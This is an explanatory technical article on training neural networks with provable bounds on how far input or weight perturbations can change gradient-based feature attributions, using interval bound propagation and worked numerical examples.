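# Training neural networks with a guaranteed limit on how far an attacker can change their feature attributions

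## Feature attributions, attacks on them, and what a guarantee means

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, that divides the credit for a single prediction by a machine-learning model among those features. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the image. For a loan application, they are entries such as income, age and existing debt. People read the scores to learn what a prediction was based on, but from 2017 onwards, researchers showed that a change to the input too small for a person to notice can rearrange the scores while the prediction stays the same.

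One response is to train a neural network so that, for a given input, we can prove that no change below a stated size can move the attribution scores by more than a stated amount. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) presented what they believed to be the first such proofs for general neural networks, along with a training method that makes them easier to obtain. These methods compute an upper limit on how much the scores can change, then adjust the network's weights to lower that limit.

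### The input gradient as an explanation

There are dozens of attribution methods, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see, such as the reference input against which a method measures each feature's contribution. A guarantee therefore has to be specific to an attribution method. Wicker and colleagues chose the input gradient, which other explanation methods commonly use.

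Write f(x) for the network's output on an input x with d features. The input gradient is the vector of derivatives

g(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, …, ∂f/∂x_d),

and its i-th entry measures how fast the output changes as feature i moves slightly. For f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ the gradient is (3, −2) at every input. In a classifier, f is usually the score of the predicted class. Wicker and colleagues differentiate the loss instead (the quantity that training minimises), which lets the same machinery explain classes other than the predicted one.

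Two popular attribution methods build on this vector. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to x. It then multiplies each entry of the average by that feature's difference from the reference. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of x, each with a little random noise added.

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so no change to the input can disturb its explanation. Neural networks are not linear. Many of them use ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, and the resulting function consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Within a piece the gradient is constant. Across a crease it jumps, and in a large network there may be a crease very near any given input. For smooth networks the corresponding statement is that

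g(x′) − g(x) ≈ H·(x′ − x),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used this approximation to explain why inputs with many features are especially vulnerable. In the simplest non-linear model, f(x) = q(w·x), w is a vector of weights and q is a smooth curve. If an attacker shifts every feature by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, each gradient entry changes, relative to its original size, by about ε·‖w‖₁·q″/q′, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length one and its entries are equal in size, that sum is √d for d features, so it is 10 for a hundred features and 100 for ten thousand. The change in the gradient can therefore be large even when each shift is too small to see. In this toy model all the scores grow or shrink by the same factor, so their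 ranking doesn't change, but in a deeper network it can.

### How an attack works

An attack on an explanation is a search for a nearby input with the same prediction but a different attribution. Ghorbani and colleagues formulated it as maximising the dissimilarity between g(x′) and g(x) over x′, subject to the predicted class staying the same and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. Here the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. All inputs within distance ε of x form the perturbation ball, which is a box under the ℓ∞ norm and round under the Euclidean norm (ℓ₂).

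Their search starts at x and works out, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would make the explanation less like the original. It moves all the pixels a small step in those directions, clips the image back into the box and repeats, 300 times in their experiments. It returns whichever image along the way has the most altered explanation while keeping its class. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, so they give the search no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, found the perturbed image with that substitute, and confirmed that the image also worked against the original network.

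Ghorbani and colleagues tried this on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with three attribution methods. No predicted label changed, and the network's confidence hardly moved. Even when they just shifted every pixel up or down at random by ε = 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The designed attacks did far more damage. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb. They also report that random noise mainly disturbed local patches and left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact, so the number of shared top pixels can fall a long way before a person would interpret the heatmap differently.

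These attacks are untargeted, meaning the attacker wants to change the explanation as much as possible, whatever the result. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the desired explanation in advance. Given a threshold τ, an untargeted attack succeeds if the new explanation is at least τ away from the original, and a targeted attack succeeds if the new explanation is within τ of the target.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how much control a targeted attacker can have over an explanation. They perturbed each image to minimise the squared distance between its explanation and a target explanation, plus a weighted squared change in the network's output. In one example, an image of a dog received the explanation for an image of a cat, and in another, the heatmap spelled out a statement that the explanation had been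 manipulated. They ran the attack on 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods, using VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. Every image kept its classification, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was of the order of 0.001, so a user who looked only at the predictions would have noticed almost nothing. Three other network architectures gave comparable results.

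An attacker with access to the model can change its feature attributions by altering its weights rather than the inputs. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) did this in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, reducing accuracy on ImageNet by about two percentage points.

### Why the remedy involves the network

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that this fragility comes from the network rather than the explanation method. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both x and x′, so if the two gradients differ sharply, the network's sensitivity really does differ between two nearly identical inputs. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) similarly complains that many tests of attribution robustness mix up the weaknesses of the method with those of a poorly trained model, and argues that a fair test should separate them.

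Smoothing the explanation and leaving the network as it is takes less compute. Dombrowski and colleagues computed explanations on a copy of the network with gentler softplus curves in place of the ReLUs. This largely undid the manipulation, and the smoothed explanations were much harder to manipulate even when the attack targeted them directly. However, the heatmap then describes the smoothed copy, while the original network still makes the decisions. Training the network itself removes that mismatch, but it can't be used to explain a model as someone has already built it.

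### The worst-case explanation change

To state a guarantee one needs a single number for how bad things can get. Choose a distance d between explanations, a norm for the inputs and a radius ε. The worst-case explanation change at x is

W(x, ε) = max d(g(x′), g(x)) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed this quantity as a general measure of explanation quality and called it max-sensitivity. They also noted that a low value means little by itself, because an explanation that never changes scores a perfect zero but gives the user no information.

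The definition does not require the prediction to stay the same, although real attacks keep it the same. Dropping this requirement only adds candidates to the maximum, so a limit on W covers every attack that preserves the label and some that do not. The limit may therefore be larger than needed for label-preserving attacks alone. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) studies the maximum with and without the requirement.

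W compares every point in the ball with the original input. A second quantity, easy to confuse with it, compares any two points with each other: the maximum of d(g(x′), g(x″)) over all pairs in the ball. Suppose there is one feature, its gradient at x is 0, and across the ball the gradient ranges from −1 to 1. Then W is 1, while the largest difference between two points is 2. Had the range been 0 to 2, both quantities would equal 2. By the triangle inequality, the pairwise difference is never smaller than W and never more than twice as large. (If d is mean squared error, as in much of this literature, the factor is four, because the distances enter squared.)

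The distinction matters in practice because Wicker and colleagues' formal definition is pairwise. For each feature, it uses the gap between the largest and smallest gradient anywhere in the ball. A limit on that gap also limits how far the feature's score can move from its original value, but the actual movement may be only half as large.

### Lower estimates and upper bounds

Finding W exactly is hard. Wang and Kong point out that maximising the change over an ℓ∞ box is NP-hard even if one replaces the gradient with its linear approximation, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. One can instead compute a number below W or a number above it.

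An attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum change in the attributions, because the x′ it finds is just one point in the ball. Random sampling, which Yeh and colleagues used to estimate max-sensitivity, has the same limitation. Such estimates can be far too low. In the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues, random noise produced a fraction of the change that 300 guided steps produced on the same images. The problem they also encountered with ReLU networks can be even more misleading. A naive search on such a network has no direction to follow, so it stays at its starting point and finds a change of zero, which could be mistaken for robustness. Wicker and colleagues note that defences against attacks on predictions have repeatedly failed in this way, holding up against known attacks until someone designed one with the defence in mind.

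A sound bound is a computed number U that is never smaller than W. It must come from a mathematical argument about the whole ball, because no finite number of trials can cover every point in it. One such argument tracks intervals through the network, and another bounds the network's curvature. If U is at most τ, then no point in the ball has an explanation more than τ away from the original. This holds however an attacker searches for such a point, including by methods not yet invented. A certificate is a proof, for one input and one ball, that the explanation cannot change by more than a stated amount. A certificate against a targeted attack instead proves that every reachable explanation stays more than τ away from the attacker's target.

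There is usually a gap between the largest change an attack achieves and the bound U. Say the tolerance τ is 0.5. If an attack achieves 0.6, the input it found proves that the explanation is not robust. If U is 0.4, the explanation is robust. If the best attack achieves 0.3 and U is 0.8, we can't tell whether it is robust. Wicker and colleagues describe their bounds as sound but not complete, meaning that a certificate is always correct but some robust inputs fail to get one. This gap is much of the reason to train with the bound, since an ordinary network may resist every attack people try and still have a U too large to certify anything.

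Not every published upper bound is sound in this sense. Wang and Kong bound the change under an ℓ₂ limit by ε times the largest singular value of the Hessian at x, which measures how strongly the gradient responds to a step in the worst direction. The bound holds if the gradient varies linearly across the ball. For a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero at almost every input, so the formula would return zero even if the gradient changed abruptly nearby. Wang and Kong avoid this by replacing ReLU with softplus. In their experiments, the bounds held against more than 10 million attacked images. This is considerable evidence that the approximation is good where they tried it, but it doesn't rule out a stronger attack that exceeds the bound. In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) instead add random noise to an input, recompute its explanation many times and derive a confidence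 interval for the median score of each feature. This method suits random errors, such as noise in a camera sensor, better than attacks, because an adversary can choose an input in the ball that random noise would almost never produce.

### Who would want a certificate

Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a pathologist who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy, and who needs to know that an imperceptibly different scan would not have produced a heatmap highlighting a different area. Lenders worry that an applicant might adjust a few entries so that the model appears to rely on gender or age. Auditors want to trust the attributions they inspect, but the guarantee gives them only limited help. Heo and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer alters a model's weights so that its explanations no longer reveal its reliance on race and sex. A certificate that covers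 only changes to the input would not expose this, because the altered explanations could still be stable under those changes.

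## Bounding every reachable gradient with intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number in a network's calculation with a lower and an upper limit. It starts from limits that cover every input in the perturbation ball and updates them at each operation, so the final limits cover every output those inputs can produce. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used IBP to train classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same throughout the ball (*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, 2018). *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as central to all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

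Wicker and colleagues applied the same idea to the input gradient. This gradient is calculated backwards, from the network's output to its input. The calculation also consists of multiplications and additions, so intervals can pass through it too. This gives each input feature an interval that contains the feature's gradient at every point in the ball. Together, these intervals form the gradient box.

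### The calculation without intervals

A network with K layers starts from z₀ = x and repeats two steps:

a_k = W_k z_{k−1} + b_k, then z_k = σ(a_k).

Here W_k is the weight matrix, b_k is the bias vector, and σ is the activation function, such as ReLU, which acts on each entry separately. The entries of a_k are the pre-activations. The last layer usually has no activation function, so each entry of a_K is the score of one class.

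The backward pass applies the chain rule. Write p_k for the derivative of the chosen class score with respect to a_k. In the last layer, p_K has a 1 in the position of that class and a 0 everywhere else. Each earlier layer follows from the one after it:

p_{k−1} = (W_kᵀ p_k) ⊙ σ′(a_{k−1}),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and σ′ is the derivative of the activation function. One last multiplication gives the input gradient, g(x) = W₁ᵀ p₁.

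The input x affects these formulas only through the activation derivatives σ′(a_k). In a ReLU network, each derivative is 0 when its neuron is off and 1 when it is on, so the gradient of a class score changes only when some neuron switches. The forward pass mainly determines which neurons could switch somewhere in the ball.

### Limits for each operation

The calculation begins with the interval [x_i − ε, x_i + ε] for each feature i. Wicker and colleagues allow a separate ε for each feature. In a loan application, for example, it can be zero for entries the applicant cannot change.

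For the affine step Wz + b, it is easiest to describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. The new centre and radius are

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. To see where the absolute values come from, consider a single output, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b. It is largest when every z_j with a positive weight sits at its upper limit and every z_j with a negative weight sits at its lower limit. In both cases, z_j adds |w_j| r_j to the value at the centre. The bias shifts the interval without widening it. As Gowal and colleagues point out, this form takes two matrix multiplications, while working directly with lower and upper limits takes four.

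The activation step is simpler. ReLU never decreases, so a pre-activation between l and u gives an activation between σ(l) and σ(u).

The activation derivative also needs limits. If l is above zero, the ReLU neuron is on for every input in the ball and its derivative is 1. If u is below zero, the neuron is always off and its derivative is 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the limits allow the neuron to be either on or off. Such a neuron is called unstable, and its derivative lies in [0, 1]. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) write all three cases as [H(l), H(u)], where H is the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Their paper, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, uses the same backward calculation to limit how far corrupted training data can move a network's weights.

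Evaluating the derivative at l and u works for ReLU because its derivative, like ReLU itself, never decreases. Some common activation functions don't meet this extra condition. The sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, always rises, but its slope peaks at 0.25 at zero and falls to about 0.197 at −1 and 1. If the pre-activation ranges over [−1, 1], the endpoints give the interval [0.197, 0.197], which leaves out the steeper slopes in between. A sound calculation has to include the peak whenever the pre-activation interval contains zero. For activation functions that both rise and fall, Wicker and colleagues describe splitting the curve at its turning points and taking the extremes over all the pieces. The same method works for derivatives.

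The backward pass then has to multiply intervals together. If one number lies in [a, b] and another in [c, d], their product lies in

[min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)].

Only the four combinations of endpoints matter, because with one number held fixed the product changes linearly with the other, so its extremes are at the ends. For an unstable ReLU neuron the second interval is [0, 1], and the product is [min(a, 0), max(b, 0)]. In other words, an unstable neuron stretches the interval until it includes zero. (Wicker and colleagues' printed formulas have the minimum and maximum the wrong way round here.)

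The rest of the backward pass uses the affine rule with W_kᵀ in place of W_k and no bias. After multiplication by W₁ᵀ, the gradient for each feature has a lower limit v_iᴸ and an upper limit v_iᵁ, and these limits define the gradient box.

The box is sound because each interval rule is sound, meaning that if an operation's true inputs lie within their intervals, its true result lies within the output interval. Applying this to every operation in the forward and backward passes shows that g(x′) is in the box for every x′ in the ball.

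Wicker and colleagues measure the fragility of an explanation with a vector δ, whose entry δ_i limits how much the gradient of feature i varies across the ball. The widths of the gradient box, v_iᵁ − v_iᴸ, satisfy this definition, though they may be larger than necessary. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) also uses δ for a single number that limits the distance between the original gradient and any other gradient in the ball. Here, δ always means the vector of widths.

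### An example with two neurons

Consider the network

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

at the input x = (1, 0.9), with ε = 0.1. The first feature ranges over [0.9, 1.1] and the second over [0.8, 1.0].

The pre-activations at the centre are 1.9 and 0.1. Both neurons have weights of size 1 on both features, so both pre-activations have radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives the intervals [1.7, 2.1] and [−0.1, 0.3]. The first neuron is on throughout the ball, so its derivative is 1. The second is unstable, so its derivative lies in [0, 1].

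If s is the derivative of the second neuron, the gradient of f is (1 + s, 1 − s). With s between 0 and 1, the gradient box is [1, 2] × [0, 1], and the fragility is δ = (1, 1).

The true set of gradients is much smaller than the box. If the second neuron is on, f(x) = 2x₁ and the gradient is (2, 0), which is also the gradient at x. If it is off, f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and the gradient is (1, 1). These are the only gradients in the ball, except on the boundary between the two pieces, where the gradient is undefined. The box also contains (1, 0), (2, 1) and all the points between these four corners. The limits are as tight as possible for each feature separately, but the box includes extra points because it lets the two entries vary independently, while in the network a single neuron controls both.

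If the ball shrinks to ε = 0.04, both radii fall to 0.08, and the pre-activations lie in [1.82, 1.98] and [0.02, 0.18]. Both neurons are on throughout the ball, so the gradient is (2, 0) everywhere and δ = (0, 0). Both widths jump from 0 to 1 as ε passes 0.05, where the second interval first touches zero.

In other networks, the limits for a single feature can also be too wide. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its gradient is 1 on both sides of zero. In a ball around zero, however, both neurons are unstable. Each contributes between 0 and 1 to the gradient, and adding the two intervals gives [0, 2]. One neuron is on exactly when the other is off, but interval arithmetic ignores such links between neurons. The excess accumulates from layer to layer, so it matters most in deep networks.

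### Starting from the loss instead of a class score

Wicker and colleagues differentiate the loss, so the backward pass has to start from an interval, because the derivative of the loss depends on the network's output, which varies across the ball. A backward pass from a class score would start from 1, the derivative of the score with respect to itself.

For squared error, with true value y and output between fᴸ and fᵁ, the starting interval is [2(fᴸ − y), 2(fᵁ − y)]. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the derivative with respect to each class score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if it is the true class. A class has its lowest probability when its own score is at its lower limit and all other scores are at their upper limits, and its highest in the opposite case. Sosnin and colleagues report that cross-entropy with more than two classes gives particularly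 loose intervals, which made their guarantees weaker than for regression or two-class problems.

The two-neuron network shows how much difference this can make. Suppose its loss is the squared error with y = 1, and ε is still 0.04, at which the gradient of f is constant. Adding the intervals for the two activations puts f between 1.84 and 2.16, so the derivative of the loss with respect to f lies in [1.68, 2.32]. The backward pass sends this interval to both neurons. The first feature's gradient is the sum of the two contributions, which lies in [3.36, 4.64], and the second's is their difference, which lies in [−0.64, 0.64]. Thus δ = (1.28, 1.28), although no neuron can switch.

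Part of this width comes from real changes in the gradient, because the loss is curved. The gradient is (4, 0) at x, and its first entry ranges from 3.68 to 4.32 within the ball. The second entry is exactly zero everywhere because its two contributions are equal and cancel, but the interval calculation bounds them separately and misses the cancellation. If a user only wants to explain a class score, starting from the score instead of the loss avoids both effects.

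### Testing whether an attack can succeed

A certificate against a particular attack also requires comparing the gradient box with the attacker's goal. Wicker and colleagues mostly measure the distance between two explanations by mean squared error, the average over features of the squared difference between their scores.

To rule out a targeted attack, find the point in the box that is nearest to the target and check whether even that point is more than τ away. Since mean squared error adds up the features separately, one can find this point one feature at a time:

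- if the target's score lies inside the feature's interval, take the target's score
- if it lies above the interval, take the upper limit
- if it lies below the interval, take the lower limit.

In the example with ε = 0.1, the box is [1, 2] × [0, 1]. Suppose an attacker wants the explanation (0, 1), which gives all the credit to x₂. The nearest point in the box is (1, 1), and its mean squared error from the target is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. This is above the threshold of τ = 0.4, which proves that no attack can succeed.

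Suppose the attacker wants (1, 0) instead. That point is in the box, so the smallest error is 0 and the test can't certify anything. But this attack would also fail at τ = 0.4, because both reachable gradients, (2, 0) and (1, 1), have an error of 0.5 from the target. The box is too coarse to prove this.

For an untargeted attack, the test uses the point in the box that is farthest from the original gradient v. For each feature i, this point takes whichever of the lower limit v_iᴸ and the upper limit v_iᵁ is farther from v_i. (The rule printed by Wicker and colleagues always gives the upper limit, but Ghitu and colleagues print the correct rule.) If the error at this point is below τ, no untargeted attack can succeed.

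In the example, the original gradient is (2, 0) and the farthest point is (1, 1), with an error of 1. This certifies the explanation for any τ above 1. The bound correctly gives no certificate for τ = 0.8, because the input (0.94, 0.96) is in the ball, its second neuron is off, and its gradient is (1, 1).

The box also limits how a feature can rank, which is closer to how people read an explanation. In Wicker and colleagues' experiments on financial data, an attack succeeds if it pushes a sensitive feature, such as gender, into the five largest scores by magnitude. The attack cannot succeed if five other features each have a smallest possible magnitude larger than the sensitive feature's largest possible magnitude. In the example, x₁ scores at least 1 and x₂ scores at most 1, so x₂ can tie with x₁ but never outrank it.

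Other measures of distance are harder to handle because they don't split up by feature. Wicker and colleagues sketch a test for cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two explanations and ignores their lengths by dividing the dot product of the two vectors by the product of their lengths. They propose bounding the numerator and the denominator separately, even if the two bounds come from different points of the box. This is sound if one combines the largest dot product with the shortest length, but it can be very loose. For the target (0, 1), the largest dot product in the example's box is 1, and the shortest explanation, (1, 0), has length 1. The bound on the similarity is therefore 1, which is the highest possible value, so it proves nothing. The closest explanation an attacker can actually reach is (1, 1), with a similarity of about 0.71.

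### What the method requires and what it costs

Wicker and colleagues assume that intervals describe the set of possible inputs, that the activation functions are monotonic, and that every layer is affine apart from its activation function. Fully connected and convolutional layers satisfy the last assumption. The method doesn't handle pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values, or batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, because intervals do not pass backwards through these layers in their usual form. Many standard image classifiers contain one or both.

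The inputs must form a box, but a certificate for the box also covers a round ball of radius ε, because the ball fits inside the box with the same ε. The box also contains many inputs outside the ball, and some of these may have very different gradients. With d features, the corners of the box are √d times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball is.

The calculation takes little compute, equivalent to four ordinary forward passes through the network according to Wicker and colleagues. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) counts two forward passes for the limits on a network's output, and the backward pass multiplies by each weight matrix twice more, once for the centres and once for the radii. Ghitu and colleagues more cautiously estimate at most four times the compute of a standard forward and backward pass. Their estimate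 allows for the more general case in which the weights are also intervals, where each matrix multiplication becomes four.

Computing the box is much faster than running the 300-step attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, which differentiates the gradient again at every step. It is fast enough to do for every example at every training step, as the training loss requires. Tighter limits are possible but take more computation.

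### Intervals on the weights

Wicker and colleagues extend the guarantee to attacks on the weights, like the one by Heo and colleagues, provided the changes are small. They let every weight w vary within [w − γ|w|, w + γ|w|], so γ = 0.025 allows each weight to change by up to 2.5% of its size. δ is defined as before, except that the largest and smallest gradients are now taken over all networks in this range. Scaling the range to each weight accounts for differences in typical weight size between layers, but a weight of exactly zero can't change, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who adds a new connection.

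The affine rule assumed exact weights. If the weights have intervals and the activations have intervals, each layer multiplies an unknown matrix by an unknown vector. Wicker and colleagues' Lemma 1 provides limits for such products. Let A be any matrix within a radius Aʳ of the centre A^μ, and let B be any matrix within Bʳ of B^μ, entry by entry. Write A = A^μ + ΔA and B = B^μ + ΔB, and multiply out:

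AB = A^μB^μ + A^μΔB + ΔA B^μ + ΔA ΔB.

No entry of ΔA is larger in size than the matching entry of Aʳ, and the same goes for ΔB and Bʳ. Each entry of AB therefore lies within

|A^μ|Bʳ + Aʳ|B^μ| + AʳBʳ

of the corresponding entry of A^μB^μ. This is the lemma. It needs only ordinary matrix multiplications, which computers do very quickly.

The lemma is sound but often looser than it needs to be. Suppose A and B are single numbers, each between 1 and 3. Both have centre 2 and radius 1, so the lemma gives their product a centre of 4 and a radius of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, which is the interval [−1, 9]. The true range is [1, 9], so the upper limit is exact but the lower limit is too low by 2. When both numbers are at their lowest, ΔA and ΔB are both −1, so their product adds 1 to the total, but the formula subtracts 1.

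For a product of two numbers, comparing the lemma with the four combinations of endpoints shows that it is exact only if at least one interval is centred at zero or has no width. Otherwise, one of its two limits is too far out. Wicker and colleagues wrongly claim that the lemma is exact except when exactly one interval is centred at zero. The intervals [−1, 1] and [1, 3] are a counterexample, because the lemma gives [−3, 3], which is the exact range. The lemma's error does not invalidate any certificate, because it only makes the limits wider.

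The excess is also modest. Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, proved that calculating with centres and radii overestimates the radius of a product by a factor of at most 1.5, for both matrices and single numbers. For [1, 3] × [1, 3], the factor is 5/4. For [0, 2] × [0, 2], it reaches the worst case of 1.5, because the lemma gives [−2, 4], with radius 3, while the true range is [0, 4], with radius 2. *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* proposes an algorithm that lowers the worst case to 1.18, but it takes nine matrix multiplications where Rump's takes four. These factors apply to a single multiplication, and a network performs many in a row.

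Checking all four combinations of endpoints for every pair of entries would avoid the excess. Wicker and colleagues do not do this during training because the many minimum and maximum operations make the limits harder to optimise with standard software. They suggest using the tighter calculation at test time, where they expect a marginal improvement.

None of this matters when only the inputs vary, because the weights are then exact, so Aʳ is zero and two of the three terms vanish. The remaining term, |W|r, is the radius in the affine rule, which is exact. The multiplications by W_kᵀ in the backward pass are exact for the same reason. The only step that multiplies two intervals of non-zero width is the entry-by-entry product with the activation derivatives, and the four-endpoint rule is exact there. For input attacks, the looseness therefore comes entirely from the lost links between neurons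 and features.

Unlike intervals on the inputs, intervals on the weights can make the gradient vary even when no neuron can switch. If the input to the two-neuron network is fixed at (1, 0.9) and all the weights can vary by 2.5%, including the two weights of 1 that add the neurons together, the second pre-activation lies within 0.025 × 1.9 = 0.0475 of 0.1. It therefore stays positive, and no neuron can switch. With exact weights, this would make the gradient of f constant, but each gradient entry is a sum of products of weights, which now vary. By the lemma, each product lies within about 0.051 of its original value, and each entry of δ is about 0.20. Very little of this comes from the looseness of the lemma, because the true range of the first gradient entry is [1.90125, 2.10125] and the lemma's lower limit is only 0.0025 too low. For narrow intervals, the excess is proportional to the product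 of the two radii, which is tiny.

The same formulas accept intervals on the inputs and the weights together, and the resulting box then covers an attacker who changes both. A guarantee on the weights holds only for changes of up to γ. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that beyond that range there will always be some classifier with a corrupted input gradient. If someone tampers with a model before an auditor receives it, the auditor can only compute a box around the altered weights. That box limits how different the original explanation could have been only if the original weights lie within γ of the altered ones, which the auditor usually cannot check.

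## Turning the bound into a training loss

The widths of the gradient box depend on the network's weights, and standard training software can calculate how each width would change if a weight changed slightly. Wicker and colleagues therefore add the widths to the training loss, so that the updates that make the network more accurate also narrow the box. Their gradient certification loss, or Grad. Cert. for short, is

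L(f(x)) + α Σᵢ δᵢ.

L is the ordinary loss, δᵢ is the width of the box for feature i, and α sets how much the widths count. The training radius ε_t sets the size of the ball around x. A second setting, γ_t, lets the weights vary too, and it is zero if only attacks on the input matter. One training step for an input x with label y looks like this:

```
loss          = L(f(x), y)
lower, upper  = gradient_box(x, ε_t, γ_t)    # interval forward and backward passes
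penalty       = sum(upper − lower)           # Σ δᵢ
total         = loss + α · penalty
weights       = weights − η · (derivative of total with respect to the weights)
```

Here η is the step size. The penalty narrows the box at the training examples but does not cap its widths. Certifying a new input still requires computing the box and running the tests. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur propose a stricter alternative that edits a network's weights so that its gradients provably satisfy hard constraints.

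Wicker and colleagues add up the widths in their main text, but in an appendix they describe the penalty as an ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Both are zero only when every width is zero, but the sum penalises all widths at the same rate, while the ℓ2 norm penalises larger widths more heavily. For 784 equal widths, one for each pixel of a small greyscale image, the sum is also 28 times the ℓ2 norm, so using the sum with the same α would give a much stronger penalty.

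The networks in their experiments are small:

| Data | Network | α | ε_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult and German Credit (financial records) | two fully connected layers of 256 neurons | 1.0 | not listed |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | two fully connected layers, or the convolutional network below | 0.5 | several values |
| MedMNIST (medical images) | two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, then 100 fully connected neurons | 0.5 | 0.01 |

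The main text gives 128 neurons per layer for the fully connected MNIST network, but the appendix gives 256. The medical-image experiments also used γ_t = 0.01, and the networks were tested with both radii at 0.025, well above the training values. Because the loss sums the widths instead of averaging them, α = 0.5 is a stronger penalty on a colour image with 2,352 values than on a greyscale one with 784.

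### How the penalty changes the weights

The effect is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

when the explanation is the gradient of f itself. A neuron that is on throughout the ball adds the constant cⱼwⱼᵢ to the gradient of feature i. An unstable neuron adds anything from zero to that amount, so it widens the interval by |cⱼ||wⱼᵢ|. Adding up over the features gives

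Σᵢ δᵢ = Σ |cⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖₁, over the unstable neurons j.

The penalty for each unstable neuron is therefore the absolute value of its outgoing weight times the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. In the two-neuron example with ε = 0.1, the second neuron is unstable. Its outgoing weight is 1 and its incoming weights are 1 and −1, so the penalty is 1 × 2 = 2, which matches the sum of the entries of δ = (1, 1).

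This penalty can be lowered by shrinking the neuron's weights or by moving the neuron away from its switching point, so that it no longer counts as unstable. Following the penalty's gradient does only the first. A ReLU neuron's derivative lies between H(l) and H(u), where l and u are the limits on the pre-activation and H is the step function. Because H is flat everywhere except at its jump, a slight change in l or u has no effect on the penalty, so the penalty provides no gradient for changing them.

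One update on the penalty alone, with α = 0.5 and η = 0.1, reduces the second neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to 0.9 and changes its incoming weights from (1, −1) to (0.95, −0.95). Its bias stays at zero. The penalty drops from 2 to 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, but the pre-activation now lies in [−0.095, 0.285], so the neuron is still unstable. Further updates shrink this interval in proportion and never raise its lower end above zero. With a bias of 0.05, the neuron would have become stable once its incoming weights had halved, but only as a side effect of the shrinking weights. In deeper networks, the extra width from an unstable neuron also passes through the layers between it and the input, so the penalty shrinks weights there too, including those of stable neurons that are on.

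Wicker and colleagues differentiate the loss, which gives the penalty a second route to the weights. The backward pass then starts from an interval that depends on the limits of the output, which change smoothly with l and u. In the two-neuron example with squared error, y = 1 and ε = 0.1, the output lies between 1.7 and 2.4, and the penalty is 8.4. Lowering the second neuron's bias by 0.01 lowers the upper limit of the output and reduces the penalty to 8.32, so training pushes the bias down. But the bias would have to fall by 0.3 for the neuron to be off throughout the ball, while a rise of 0.1 would keep it on throughout. The penalty therefore pushes the neuron towards the more distant of its two stable states.

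*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) introduces a loss that directly moves neurons away from their switching points. For a neuron with pre-activation z, the distance from x to the nearest input that would switch it is |z|/‖∇z‖₂, if no other neuron switches first. The smallest such distance over all neurons is the radius of a round ball in which the gradient provably stays constant. The goal is to enlarge this radius, but the minimum and the division make it hard to optimise, so the paper uses a smoother penalty modelled on support vector machines, which fit a boundary as far as possible from the data. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron's distance is 0.1/√2, or about 0.07, and raising that neuron's bias increases the distance. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein,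 2018) uses a related penalty that also enlarges the distance to the decision boundary, because it aims to protect predictions.

The distance used by Lee and colleagues treats all neurons equally, even one whose outgoing weight is so close to zero that switching it would barely change the gradient. Grad. Cert. penalizes each neuron in proportion to how much it could change the gradient. It also needs only the interval passes, whereas the method of Lee and colleagues requires the gradient of every neuron with respect to the input.

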